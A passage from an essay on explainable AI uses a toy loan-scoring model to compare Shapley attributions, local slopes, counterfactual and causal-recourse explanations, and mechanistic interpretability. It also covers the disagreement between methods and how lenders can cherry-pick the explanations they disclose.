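Our applicant's income counts against her when she is compared with Ruth and in her favour when she is compared with Omar. Both statements are true because they answer different contrastive questions, the kind van Fraassen thought lay behind every "why". In the last row, the baseline is a group, as it usually is with SHAP, which takes a sample of the training data. Income gets exactly 0 there, although the model uses it and it made a difference in both comparisons.

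The local slope, which measures how fast the score changes as one input moves slightly from its present value, gives yet another answer. For our applicant it is +1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for years in the job, because time in the job doesn't affect the score until she has completed two years. So her short time in the job is irrelevant if we ask about a small change, but it is the main thing against her if we compare her with Omar.

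An attribution also depends on which output is divided among the features. Practitioners normally apply SHAP to the score, but our applicant asked about the refusal. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and compare her with Ruth again, debt and years get −½ each and income gets nothing. Replacing Ruth's income with our applicant's would not have cost Ruth the loan, whichever of her other features we also changed. Explaining the refusal with an attribution of the score would therefore count our applicant's income against her, even though it contributed nothing to the refusal in this comparison.

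Calculating v(S) also requires choosing how to fill in the inputs outside S. The comparison with Ruth runs eight applications through the model, and six of them are hybrids that nobody submitted. With more inputs, hybrids can become absurd, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of filling in the missing inputs. The interventional version draws them from the whole population and ignores how inputs go together. The observational version draws them only from people who share the values in S, which avoids the absurd hybrids. But, as Bilodeau and colleagues note from earlier work, it can give a large share to an input the model ignores when that input helps predict one the model uses. This would be an error for an engineer checking what the model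 responds to, though someone studying borrowers rather than the model might find it informative.

### How often the methods disagree

Different tools give different answers about the same prediction, as one would expect with so many choices to make. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

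The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. One of them, sign agreement, is the share of the top k features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. The comparisons with Ruth and Omar have a sign agreement of only two thirds over all three inputs, even though the formula, the model and the applicant are the same.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches almost identically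 (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with a model's complexity because the methods then make different errors. They may be right, but correct attributions already differ for the loan model, which is about as simple as a network can be. Disagreement can therefore mean that at least one method is wrong, or that the methods measure different things. One has to find out which before choosing between them.

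Practitioners seldom have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, about 25 participants, half of them from universities, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Inferring the model's behaviour from the numbers

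People often misread an attribution as a prediction. A positive number for an input doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the score, and a 0 doesn't mean that changing it would have no effect. In the loan model, our applicant's debt of 30,000 euros gets a positive number when she is compared with an applicant who owes 50,000, yet more debt would lower her score. Her income got 0 when she was compared with Ruth and Omar together, yet more income would raise her score.

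Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference from the baseline, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the number that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

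The theorem concerns somebody who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, for example that more of it raises the output or that more of it lowers the output. Specificity is the chance that she keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she switches to the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The result is

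specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The first assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, which nearly every baseline does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

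The loan example is enough to show how the proof works. Imagine a second lender with the model

score = h1 + max(0, 2 − Y) + 1.5 · max(0, Y − 2) − 1

The second lender's model gives our applicant a score of 1 and Ruth a score of 6, just as the first lender's does, and the Shapley values are again −1, −2 and −2. But another six months in the job would lower our applicant's score by half a point at the second lender and leave it unchanged at the first. The attribution gives only the total effect of going from Ruth's four years in the job to our applicant's one, not how the score changes between those values.

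To see whether this worst case arises with real training, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution could be used to predict the direction of the effect, or whether there would be much effect at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over slightly noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. The networks were fairly small, and the tests used small changes, which suits local methods. However, people commonly want to learn the effect of small changes from an attribution.

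Despite the theorem, all of these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the slope gives the right answer for any model if the change is small enough. Anyone who can query the model can also skip the attribution and try the change. Running our applicant's file with 1, 2, 3 and 4 years gives scores of 1, 1, 2 and 3, so four queries answer the question. The number of queries needed rises steeply with more inputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time.

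Shapley values correctly divide the difference between our applicant and Ruth, and the theorem doesn't show that they are false. They fail when people use them to answer a question about small changes, which has a different explanandum.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the result from the opposite side. It proves its own impossibility theorem for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which it presents as the more surprising kind of failure, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the loan model, we might treat income and debt as a group. The group would score −3 when the applicant is compared with Ruth and 0 when compared with Omar, and we would not have to split h1 between the two features. But the applicant would no longer learn which of them to work on.

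### How much one attribution rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything new about the model. Suppose she knows that the model belongs to some set of functions, and she has seen her own score. She can narrow the set to the functions that give her this score. The explanation then lets her rule out the functions that would have come with a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the set is now strictly less complex than it was before the explanation, where complexity means how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

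By this standard, what the applicant already knows about the model matters a great deal. Her score is 1 and her slopes are +1, −1 and 0. If she knew that the model was linear, she could write it in full as score = I − D. If she knew only that the score was a differentiable function of the inputs, the slopes would tell her nothing about any other application, because such a function can change arbitrarily sharply just beyond her own inputs. Her assumption also has to be true. The loan model isn't linear, and if she thought it was, she would wrongly conclude that years in the job never count.

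SHAP can also be uninformative, even though it draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. With three inputs, it gives three equations for seven unknown averages, and a flexible model can satisfy them in countless ways. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees (models that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs) if the trees' depth has a known limit, but not if they can be arbitrarily deep.

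Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further assurances, current local explanations provide no "tangible information". But an uninformative attribution can still be correct, and many recipients only want to know about one decision. They answer that the methods themselves probe the model on other inputs, so the results ought to reveal something about how it behaves there. That is a fair demand to make of an auditor's tool, but less obviously a fair one to make of a letter to an applicant. Their definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however slight, and they do not yet have a measure of how simple a model must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

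The paper's title also overstates its theorems, because some explanations are informative even for very complex models. One kind is a rule that holds for every case in a region, such as "the model refuses everyone who earns at most 40,000 euros, owes at least 30,000 and has been in the job for three years or less". This rule is true of the loan model, and it would rule out many alternatives whatever the model was. Slopes also become more informative if the lender states where they hold. Our applicant's slopes stay the same as long as her income and debt each change by less than 5,000 euros and she has been in the job for less than two years. If she is told this, she can work out the score of every application in that region.

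### Four checks and what they miss

Anyone judging an attribution should first ask for the baseline, or for the neighbourhood if the method uses one, because the numbers have no definite meaning without it. They also have to ask why this comparison answers the applicant's question, since a lender can state its baseline honestly and still choose an unsuitable one. A lender that would rather talk about job tenure than debt can choose Omar as the baseline, and every figure in its letter will be correct.

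A surrogate should then predict the model's outputs on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The result depends on where those inputs come from, since the flat line predicts perfectly below two years and fails above. An average can also obscure a large error at an important point. The wider line has an R² of 0.78 but is furthest off at two years, where the model's behaviour changes. Shapley values make no predictions, so the nearest equivalent is to check that they add up to the difference from the baseline. That catches arithmetic errors, but in the comparison with Ruth, −5, 0 and 0 would pass as easily as −1, −2 and −2, because both sets sum to −5. Günther and colleagues also show that a provider can manipulate SHAP by changing how the model treats combinations that never occur in the data. The model's decisions about real people stay the same, so a test on real applications would not detect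 the manipulation.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that a stable method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. People often forget the second requirement, which is the one that exposes explanations with no connection to the model. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which several heatmap methods produced strikingly similar pictures for a trained network and for an untrained one with random parameters, so the pictures did not show what the trained network had learned.

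A stability test can also reject an accurate explanation. The loan model's slope for years in the job jumps from 0 to 1 between 1.9 and 2.1 years. A method that reports the jump describes the model correctly, while one that smooths it over is more stable but less accurate. If similar cases receive different explanations, one has to query the model to learn whether the difference comes from the method or the model.

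Most applicants can't run any of these tests, because they see only one decision and one explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an outside auditor or a group of users could pool decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. They prove limits on how many queries this takes and conclude that such auditing is hard.

Practitioners most readily check whether different methods agree. Schuster and Boge support this check if the methods have the same goal, each passes the stability criterion by itself, and they do not agree on everything regardless of the case. The reasoning is that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. However, many attribution methods are closely related. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular ones, including LIME and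 a version of SHAP, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, plain slopes and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the tabular data, as expected, since SmoothGrad is an average of plain slopes.

Our applicant could ask for the plain slope, SmoothGrad with a little noise, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood. All three would give her years in the job a score of 0, even though the model would have approved her loan if she had been there three years longer and nothing else had changed. If she took the scores to mean that her short time in the job had not counted against her, she would be wrong, even though three methods agreed.

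## Judging a counterfactual explanation

The attributions gave our applicant's years in the job a 0, so she could not have learned from them that three more years would have got her the loan. A lender that gives her a counterfactual explanation tells her about such a change directly.

A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal must describe a change that would reverse the decision. The change must also be small, because a million euros of extra income would reverse almost any refusal, and knowing that would help almost nobody. If the lender offers the change as recourse, meaning something the applicant can do to get a different decision, the applicant must be able to make it. Whether a change is small depends on how one measures size, and whether the applicant can make it depends on facts about her life that the model doesn't contain.

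Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the approach popular in 2017 with *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and find out what would change the result next time, without the company having to publish its model. (The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned similar information as one possible way to explain an automated credit assessment.)

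### Searching for the nearest approval

The method of Wachter and her colleagues looks for the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the application as submitted, f gives the model's score, and y′ is the score we want, which is 3 for our applicant. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score. For her unaltered application it is (1 − 3)² = 4, and it falls to 0 when the altered application scores exactly 3. The last term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the submitted application and the altered one, x′. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance.

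If λ is too small, the search returns a change that doesn't work. Suppose λ is 1, only the debt may change, and we measure distance in the model's own units of 10,000 euros. The search then stops at a repayment of 15,000 euros, where the sum is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. A repayment of 20,000 euros gives a higher sum, 0 + 2 = 2, although only this larger repayment would get the applicant the loan. With λ = 10, the search stops at 19,500 euros, which is still 500 euros short. Wachter and her colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. A developer should still check the decision itself, since a score of 2.99 is a refusal.

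Our applicant can reach a score of 3 by changing any one of her three inputs.

| Change | New score | Distance in the model's units | Distance divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls by 20,000 euros | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Income rises by 20,000 euros | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three more years in the job | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

The counterfactuals that change debt and income are nearest in the model's units, but those units are arbitrary. If the lender recorded money in thousands of euros, both would be at a distance of 20, and the counterfactual that changes the years would be nearest.

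Wachter and her colleagues avoid this by dividing each change by the feature's spread in the data and adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. The last column assumes spreads of 2 for income, 2 for debt and 6 for years in the job, so the counterfactual that changes years in the job is the nearest, whatever units the lender uses.

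How the changes are combined also affects which counterfactual is nearest. If she earned 10,000 euros more and owed 10,000 less, the model would also approve her loan. Adding up the changes in the model's units gives a distance of 2, the same as for debt alone or income alone. Straight-line distance gives √2 (about 1.41), so this combination becomes the nearest. Wachter and her colleagues prefer adding because it tends to produce explanations that change few features.

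Dividing by the spread solves the problem of units, but the spread measures how much borrowers differ from each other, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for one borrower to change. Some people have been in their jobs for decades, so the spread in job tenure is large and three years look like a small step, but our applicant still has to wait three years. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan identify several easily overlooked assumptions, including developers' assumption that they can make features comparable by looking only at the distribution of the training data.

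Counterfactual explanations can rest on several other assumptions. One is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. Another is that features matter only for the decision at hand. But if our applicant stays in a job for three more years to satisfy a lender, they could miss a better job elsewhere.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the lender tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with 20,000 euros less debt. She could understand this in three ways:

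- The model's function gives a different output for an application with that debt.
- If she repays 20,000 euros, the lender will approve her next application.
- Repaying 20,000 euros would make her more likely to pay back a loan.

The first claim is true. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a claim of this kind isn't causal, although he had earlier used Woodward's causal account to explain what models do. A machine learning model approximates a mathematical function. As software, it is also a specification that many computers can run, and it isn't identical to any of them. Causal processes occur in the computer's chip, but people who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the function. Buijsman thinks we can keep most of Woodward's account if we replace causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different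 if the input had been different.

Giving up causation brings back the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. An equation has no direction, so it can't show why the application explains the score rather than the reverse. Some philosophers answer that the reverse inference is indeterminate, because a score of 3 could come from less debt, more income or more years. Buijsman points out that counterfactual methods remove this indeterminacy, since they are designed to find the one nearest input that gives a chosen output. With the spreads above, "if her score had been 3, she would have been in her job for four years" is as definite as the inference from years to score. He argues instead that the order of execution gives the explanation its direction. A computer needs the application before it can calculate the score, and overwriting the score during a run doesn't change the application.

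This answer doesn't cover every explanation of a model. For example, a theorem shows that, except in special cases, a model can't satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. The theorem explains why a model that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, but this explanation doesn't depend on any order of execution. Buijsman therefore accepts that explanations can get their direction from more than one source.

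A lender's system may not be purely abstract, since the applicant deals with a particular computer that may malfunction. Buijsman allows for this by saying that the computer and the function agree only when there are no bugs or faults. His distinction is useful even to someone who rejects his view of software, because it separates the first claim from the second. Anyone who can run the function can settle the first claim without knowing anything about the applicant's life.

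The second claim is causal on any view, and it can be false when the first is true. Suppose our applicant raises the 20,000 euros by selling the van she uses to earn 10,000 euros a year from weekend deliveries. Her debt falls to 10,000 euros, but her income also falls, to 30,000. Her score is then max(0, 3 − 1) + 0 = 2, and the model refuses her again because the sale reduced her income, which the counterfactual held constant.

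Side effects can also help her. If she repays the debt out of her salary over two years, she will have been in her job for three years by the end, which adds a point to her score. With that point, repaying 10,000 euros would be enough, so the lender would have told her to repay more than she needed to.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera (2021) therefore propose searching for the least demanding action rather than the nearest altered input. Their method, causal recourse, uses a causal model to predict how an action would change the applicant's other features before checking the decision. Under this method, selling the van alone would not be a solution. Selling it and waiting two more years would work, as would keeping it and waiting three. But the lender would have to know that the van earns her money, which the application doesn't show.

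The second claim also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model. Barocas and his colleagues list this among the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. König and colleagues point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) that if many applicants follow such advice and the lender then refits the model to the resulting data, the advice may stop working.

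The third claim can be false even if the other two are true. Our applicant could borrow 20,000 euros from her brother, who doesn't report to any credit agency, and use it to repay her recorded debt. The model would approve her loan, though she would owe as much as before. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), König and colleagues argue that recommending such actions amounts to advising applicants to fool the model. They would recommend only actions that improve what the model is meant to predict, which here is her ability to repay. That protects the lender, and it may protect her from a loan she can't afford. If she only wants to contest the refusal, she may need only the first claim.

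### From one altered application to a rule

Even a true counterfactual covers only one altered case. On Woodward's account, an explanation needs a generalization that covers both the actual case and the altered one. Someone given only the counterfactual has to guess that generalization. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), an image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. When the shovel was red or blue, the classifier labelled the dragonfly correctly. The change is small and reverses the decision, but we can't tell from it whether the error came from yellow shovels, yellow objects in general or some accident of this photograph.

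The lender could tell our applicant the rule that income must exceed debt by at least 30,000 euros during the first two years in a job. She could then work out that repaying 20,000 euros would be enough, as would earning 10,000 more and owing 10,000 less, but that selling the van would not. Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper if its generalization lets us answer more what-if questions. By this standard, the rule is deeper than any single counterfactual. It also uses a better variable, the gap between income and debt. The model's decision depends on that gap however it comes about, just as Sophie the pigeon responded to red whatever the shade.

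Some evidence suggests that people do need rules. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) studied a system that advises on insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases with each decision were no better than participants without explanations at identifying the important factor or predicting the system's advice. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, perhaps because each rule applied to only one decision.

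A complex model may have no short rule that covers every case. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the provider keeps the counterfactual but adds a card explaining which conclusions the recipient can draw from it.

In one example, a 32-year-old applicant earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. If she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, she relies on two assumptions. The first is monotonicity, which means that a higher income, or a balance above the suggested one, will not lead to another refusal. The second is stability of the counterfactual, which means that the advice will still work after small changes in her other features, such as her age. She might also assume stability around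 the input, which means that the same change would work for people similar to her.

A counterfactual is stable if each feature has a range, extending on both sides of the counterfactual's value, such that the model approves every application within all the ranges. It is stable around the input if there are such ranges around the original application, and the model refuses every application within them but approves each one after the change the counterfactual proposes. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative, in the sense they had earlier applied to attributions, and that one with neither is uninformative. Monotonicity alone does not make a counterfactual informative.

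The smallest changes for our applicant fail both tests. If she reduces her debt to 10,000 euros, her score is exactly 3, and the slightest fall in income would lead to another refusal. Someone who earns 100 euros less would not get the loan by repaying the same amount. This problem is common because, when features vary continuously, the nearest approved application tends to lie on the boundary between approval and refusal. Requiring a change to be small therefore conflicts with requiring it to be stable.

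The lender can give her a margin by suggesting that she repay 25,000 euros. It could also state on the card that the model will approve her as long as she earns at least 37,500 euros and owes at most 7,500. She could then see that selling the van, which would reduce her income to 30,000 euros, would take her outside that range. The card doesn't replace a causal model, because it wouldn't show a less careful applicant that selling a van lowers her income.

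Günther and colleagues produced a card for a decision tree trained on Deutschmark-era data about German borrowers. The card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 DM. The advice holds as long as she has more than that amount saved and doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. An applicant who received only the counterfactual might well open a checking account too, with no reason to expect that this could lose her the loan.

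A stable range can be uselessly narrow, so the card has to state its size. The applicant has no access to the model, so she has to trust the provider to work out the ranges correctly. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so we don't yet know whether applicants would understand the cards.

### Five types of counterfactual

Counterfactuals also differ in how much they guarantee. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider nine axioms that one might want a method for generating counterfactuals to satisfy. They prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations of these axioms, and that the axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual.

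Each type is either a necessary or a sufficient reason. A necessary reason is a set of values in the application whose absence would change the decision, whatever replaced them, while a sufficient reason is a set of values whose presence would change it. Both kinds can be global, explaining a whole class of decisions, or local, explaining a single decision. Amgoud and Cooper call a local reason "sceptical" if it guarantees a different decision in every relevant case and "credulous" if one case is enough. Their framework requires each feature to have a finite number of values, so the examples below restrict the loan model's inputs to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

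| Type | What it consists of | Example for our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | values that every refused application has | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | values of hers that she could replace with any others and be approved | none |
| Global sufficient reason | values that guarantee approval for anyone who has them | an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 10,000 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, but using only values she doesn't have now | five years in the job |
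| Credulous sufficient reason | new values that lead to approval when put into her application | a debt of 10,000 euros |

Amgoud and Cooper show that methods that look for the nearest altered input all produce the last type, which is the least demanding. Nearly every method in the literature works this way. For our applicant, four years in the job would be enough if her income and debt stayed the same. The stronger guarantee requires five years. The model would then approve her whatever happened to her income or debt, because h2 alone would be 3.

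One of the impossibility results explains why developers don't always provide the stronger type. No method can always return an answer, use only values the applicant doesn't have, and guarantee approval for everyone who has those values. For example, a model might approve women only if they earn more than 50,000 euros and men only if they earn 50,000 or less. It would approve a woman with a lower income if she earned more than 50,000, or if she were a man with the same income. But it refuses men with high incomes, so neither a high income, nor being a man, nor both together guarantees approval. The only counterfactuals for her that consist entirely of new values are therefore credulous ones.

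Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because psychologists have found that people prefer short explanations, and a necessary reason covers many possible changes at once. But they haven't tested the five types on users, and necessary reasons can easily be missing, as in the loan model. Our applicant's debt counted against her, but it isn't a necessary reason in their sense, because reducing it from 30,000 euros to 20,000 would not have got her the loan.

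### Which counterfactual the lender discloses

Several changes would have got our applicant the loan, and a lender that mentions only one of them may choose it out of self-interest. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But Bob had also found that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have disclosed this one.

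Hinns and colleagues call a disclosed counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first under the provider's procedure, which consists of the models, the methods for generating counterfactuals and a utility function that ranks the results. Under this strict definition, a lender that skips the top-ranked change because the applicant can't carry it out is also cherry-picking, unless the ranking already accounts for feasibility.

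The definition also refers to the procedure that the provider really used, but an auditor sees only the one that the provider reports. Hinns and colleagues call leaving out or misreporting part of the real procedure "omittance". For example, a provider can look at all the counterfactuals and then report a ranking that puts its favourite first. In one of their examples, a change of income and gender ranks first by the number of features changed, while a different change that leaves gender alone ranks first by distance, with 1.025 against 1.044. Both rankings are standard. If our applicant's lender wants her to wait rather than repay, it could do the same simply by saying that it divides distances by their spreads.

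Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking with different levels of access. In the first tests, the auditor had the provider's code and random seeds, the numbers that make a random procedure repeatable. The provider ran a counterfactual tool called DiCE ten times for each person in a sample of census data, and secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the code and find nearer ones. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changed features, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. It had to examine 100 cases to find eight in which the provider had passed over a better counterfactual.

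An auditor without the seeds may miss cherry-picking if they only check whether the disclosed counterfactuals are worse than they should be. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the restriction on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better than the honest ones. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and the restriction may steer it away from poor ones. Changing the seeds often affected the results more than the cherry-picking did. These experiments rely mostly on one dataset and one tool, so the figures may not apply to other methods. Still, any method that searches at random gives a provider some choice over which explanations to disclose.

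An auditor who has only the explanations can hardly ever detect cherry-picking unless the provider has said what kind of model it uses. If the provider claims that its model is linear, for example, its explanations should not fit a pattern like the one above, with opposite income rules for women and men. No linear model can produce that pattern, so if the explanations do fit it, something in the provider's account must be false.

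Alice's case also shows that choosing a feasible counterfactual can mislead. Bob's advice met the norm for recourse: it was true, she could follow it, and it worked. The counterfactual about her gender fails that norm because she can't be expected to act on it, but she would have needed it to contest the decision. A lender that looks only for feasible changes will never disclose it, even if nobody there intends to hide anything.

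Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that the trend towards feasible and actionable explanations has ethical costs for this sort of reason. They think that recourse explanations are ethically undermined by being open to hacking, and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead. Barocas and his colleagues had made the related point that whoever chooses the features to highlight has the power to influence what the applicant does next. But giving up recourse altogether would be a loss to applicants such as Alice, who did get her loan.

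Hinns and colleagues propose restricting the provider's choices in advance. Providers would disclose their full procedure, including the seeds and the amount of computing. If a method is random, they would commit to a set of seeds beforehand or combine the results from several seeds. Regulators and other rule-makers in a sector such as banking would agree on the distance measures, methods and constraints that every provider must use. Our applicant's lender could then no longer switch between the last two columns of the table after seeing the results. An auditor who reproduces a reported run still can't rule out that the provider tried other runs and didn't report them.

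A lender can also give one counterfactual as advice and another as grounds for contesting the decision. Bob could have presented the raise and the two years to Alice as advice, and separately told her that the model would have accepted a man with the same income and experience. She could then have followed the advice and still contested the refusal.

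## Judging a mechanistic explanation

The engineer who has to vouch for the loan model wants to know how it computes its scores. She can't learn this from attributions or counterfactuals.

Suppose a rival lender has a model with different parts, which we can call the twin. It has no unit h1, and two other units do that work instead:

- p = I − D
- q = max(0, D − I)
- h2 = max(0, Y − 2)
- score = p + q + h2

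The unit p has no ReLU, so its value can be negative. It measures income minus debt, and q measures the shortfall when debt is larger than income. If income covers the debt, q is 0 and p equals h1. If it doesn't, q cancels p, and h1 is also 0. The twin therefore gives every possible application the same score as the original. LIME, Shapley values and the search for the nearest approval need only a model's outputs, so they return the same results for both.

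The difference matters when the engineer wants to change a model. Suppose she believes that the first unit in each model holds the applicant's surplus income, and she decides that a surplus should count half as much. Halving the weight on h1 does this in the original. If she halves the weight on p in the twin, however, an applicant who earns 20,000 euros, owes 80,000 and started her job a year ago, with p = −6 and q = 6, now scores −3 + 6 + 0 = 3 and gets the loan.

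Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can agree with a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations (the values of the model's units during a run). The explanation "Subtract debt from income, count a negative result as 0, and add the years beyond two" is faithful to the original in both ways, but only behaviourally faithful to the twin. For someone who earns 20,000 euros and owes 50,000, it gives an intermediate value of 0 where the twin has −3 and 3.

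### Four conditions

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in this field if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it describes the network rather than the system around it. A language model only calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and other software picks one and may let the model use tools. At our lender, a clerk's power to override a refusal belongs to the system.
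- Ontic: the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes from cause to effect without a gap. "All metals expand when heated" cites a law. A mechanistic explanation adds that the atoms in a hot rod vibrate harder and so sit further apart.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

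A Shapley value fails the third condition because it goes straight from the inputs to the score.

The second condition is hard to check, since nobody can look into a large network and see that it contains, say, a detector for curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and goes on doing so when researchers intervene on the network, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the explanation were not at least roughly true. Predicting the activations is essential to this argument. The twin shows that an account of the wrong mechanism can get every output right, so success with outputs alone would be no coincidence at all. (They also hold that the true explanation is unique, which is a further claim.)

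The first condition limits what such an explanation can achieve. People deal with whole systems, and a system that lets a model run for hours with tools, or combines several models, may behave in ways that no explanation of a single network predicts.

### A complete trace and what it lacks

The lender could print every step of the calculation by which the original model gave our applicant a score of 1. This trace meets all four conditions because it concerns the network, mentions only quantities that occur in it, leaves no gap, and would be wrong if any step came out differently.

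The trace has so few steps that it reads like an explanation, but a trace of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would not. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish valid explanations from good ones. They judge how good a valid explanation is by its explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and consider three of them the most important for choosing between explanations.

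An explanation can be simple in that it mentions few things, takes few bits to write down, or could be generated by a short program. These measures sometimes rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field has not settled on one. A trace is as complicated as the network, so it is not simple by any of them.

The fruitfulness of an explanation E is P(new data | E), the probability it gives to observations that researchers did not have when they devised it. Its accuracy is P(old data | E), the probability it gives to the observations they used to devise it. Our applicant's trace is not fruitful because it doesn't predict anything about the next applicant.

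An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the value of

log P(old data | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. "The score is the surplus plus the years beyond two" passes this test. Adding "except for applicants born in May" makes it longer without improving the fit. A trace of a large network does badly because one can usually alter a single weight slightly without affecting the results.

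Other virtues include consistency, appeal to general laws, and unification, which is the ability to explain many observations together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research is weak on unification because researchers tend to study each circuit by itself.

Their definition of a virtue doesn't quite account for the trace. The trace is certainly true, so its complexity can't be a sign that it is false. Its fault is that it is useless to its reader, and usefulness is a separate part of the norm from truth. Simplicity can even favour a false explanation. "Surplus plus years beyond two" is shorter than "balance plus shortfall plus years beyond two" and fits the outputs equally well, so an engineer who had only the outputs would prefer it for the twin too, and she would need data on activations to find her mistake.

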